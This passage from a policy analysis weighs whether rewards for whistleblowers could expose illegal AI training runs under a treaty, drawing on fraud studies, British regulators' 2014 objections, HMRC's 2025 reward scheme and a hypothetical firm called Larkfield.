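Beri and Baker found that at least two-thirds of the whistleblowers they studied first spoke up within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Few could expect a reward, so the finding suggests how long people take when they have no financial reason to wait. A year is quick for a fraud that lasts three years, the median in the sample, but far too slow for Larkfield's 73-day run.

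Competition between insiders should shorten the delay. Under the False Claims Act, a person cannot bring a lawsuit that repeats an earlier one, so anyone who waits risks losing the whole reward to a colleague. This incentive is weaker in a small team where each member trusts the others to stay quiet.

Officials may cause more delay than informants. A False Claims Act case typically stays secret for about two years while the government investigates. In the cases Dey and colleagues studied, the litigation then took another 1.3 years on average. To stop a training run, someone would have to check a credible tip within days, whatever the informant's motives.

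### The British case against rewards

Britain's two main financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), studied the American programmes in 2013. They visited the SEC and other agencies, and the FCA sent a member of staff to work at the SEC. The regulators' *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (2014) advised Parliament against copying the American programmes.

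The regulators had found no evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of reports. They expected rewards to encourage malicious rumours and to tempt people to lure others into crimes and then report them. A defence lawyer could tell the court that a witness stood to profit from a conviction. Firms might find it harder to persuade staff to raise problems internally. Well-paid bankers would want perhaps millions of pounds for doing what was arguably their duty, while most whistleblowers would get nothing. Whistleblowers told the regulators they would prefer better protection for everyone.

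The claim about evidence was premature, because the SEC had made only a handful of awards by then and there was hardly anything to measure. Later research also weakens the argument about internal reporting. Dey and colleagues found that larger rewards did not reduce the share of whistleblowers who had first told their employer. The regulators' own records do support some caution about American statistics. Whistleblowing cases at the FCA rose by 55 per cent in 2012 and 42 per cent in 2013 without any reward. In 2014/15 the FCA received 1,340 reports, of which 24 per cent were useful for enforcement or consumer protection, or otherwise of significant value, according to Allen & Overy's *Under fire?*.

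The concern about rewarded witnesses applies strongly to an AI crime that carries a long prison sentence. Jurors may distrust an engineer who expects $10 million if the accused is convicted. A bounty for locating a chip cluster mostly avoids this problem, because prosecutors can rely on the chips and logs and may not need the engineer's testimony.

British policy has since moved towards rewards for information that brings in money. The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), had long paid informants small discretionary sums, totalling about £1 million in 2023/24, according to Clifford Chance's *A sign of things to come* (2025). In November 2025 it launched a scheme based on the American tax programme. The scheme offers 15 to 30 per cent of the tax collected when a report brings in at least £1.5 million, according to HMRC's *Reporting serious tax avoidance or evasion*. The smallest award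 under that formula is £225,000, almost a quarter of what HMRC paid all its informants in 2023/24.

HMRC is still cautious in some ways under the new scheme. It can refuse to pay, and it gives nothing to people who report anonymously, who planned the evasion, or who learned of it as civil servants. Those rules would exclude many of the people whose reports are most needed to enforce an AI treaty. HMRC warns that payment may come years after a report, so the scheme's results will not be clear for some time.

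### From fraud to AI violations

Some differences between AI and fraud make reporting more likely in AI. An undeclared cluster is easier to verify than false accounts, and some AI researchers believe that the technology could kill everyone, which is a stronger moral reason to speak up than most frauds provide. Most of the other differences make reporting less likely.

Pay is the most obvious difference between AI staff and the whistleblowers who have been studied. About 59 per cent of the lawsuits that Dey and colleagues studied came from ordinary employees below management level, and the expected reward of $140,000 was worth about three years of a typical salary. The same sum would replace only 15 weeks' pay for the Larkfield engineer, and leading researchers can earn far more still. Beri and Baker quote Sam Altman's claim that Meta offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million.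 No study has tested whether rewards work on people who would give up that much pay.

Insiders at an AI company may also believe in what it is doing. Larkfield's engineers may think that the treaty is a mistake and that their model will benefit humanity, whereas employees who discover that their hospital bills for nonexistent patients rarely think the fraud serves a good cause. AI engineers also work in a small field where people change jobs often and know each other socially. The fear of losing social standing, which affected about half or more of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers, could be stronger there.

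The fraud research also suggests that a 64 per cent chance of an insider's report is too optimistic. In 2023 Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light. They based this on what happened after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, when new auditors examined its former clients unusually closely and found frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden. If employees expose 14 per cent of detected frauds, they expose about 5 per cent of all frauds. At the healthcare rate of 41 per cent, they would expose about 14 per cent of all frauds.

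This calculation is crude, because rewards may also raise the share of frauds that come to light. But if insiders' reports created a 14 per cent chance of Larkfield being punished and inspections independently created a 20 per cent chance, the combined chance would be about 31 per cent. Deterring the firm would then require a fine of $1.6 billion, which it could not pay. A government should probably plan its inspections as if rewards would expose only a minority of illegal runs.

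The evidence on rewards comes from people who could hire a lawyer and collect their money openly, so it applies least to secret state projects. Beri and Baker's sample does include state secrets. Intelligence was its most common industry, with a fifth of the cases, and 43 per cent of cases involved governments. But those whistleblowers mostly lived in democracies with a free press, and they still faced severe risks. Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner leaked American secrets anonymously and went to prison after the government identified them. An engineer in a secret laboratory in a more repressive country would have more to fear, and a reward paid as a percentage of a fine would do little to change that.
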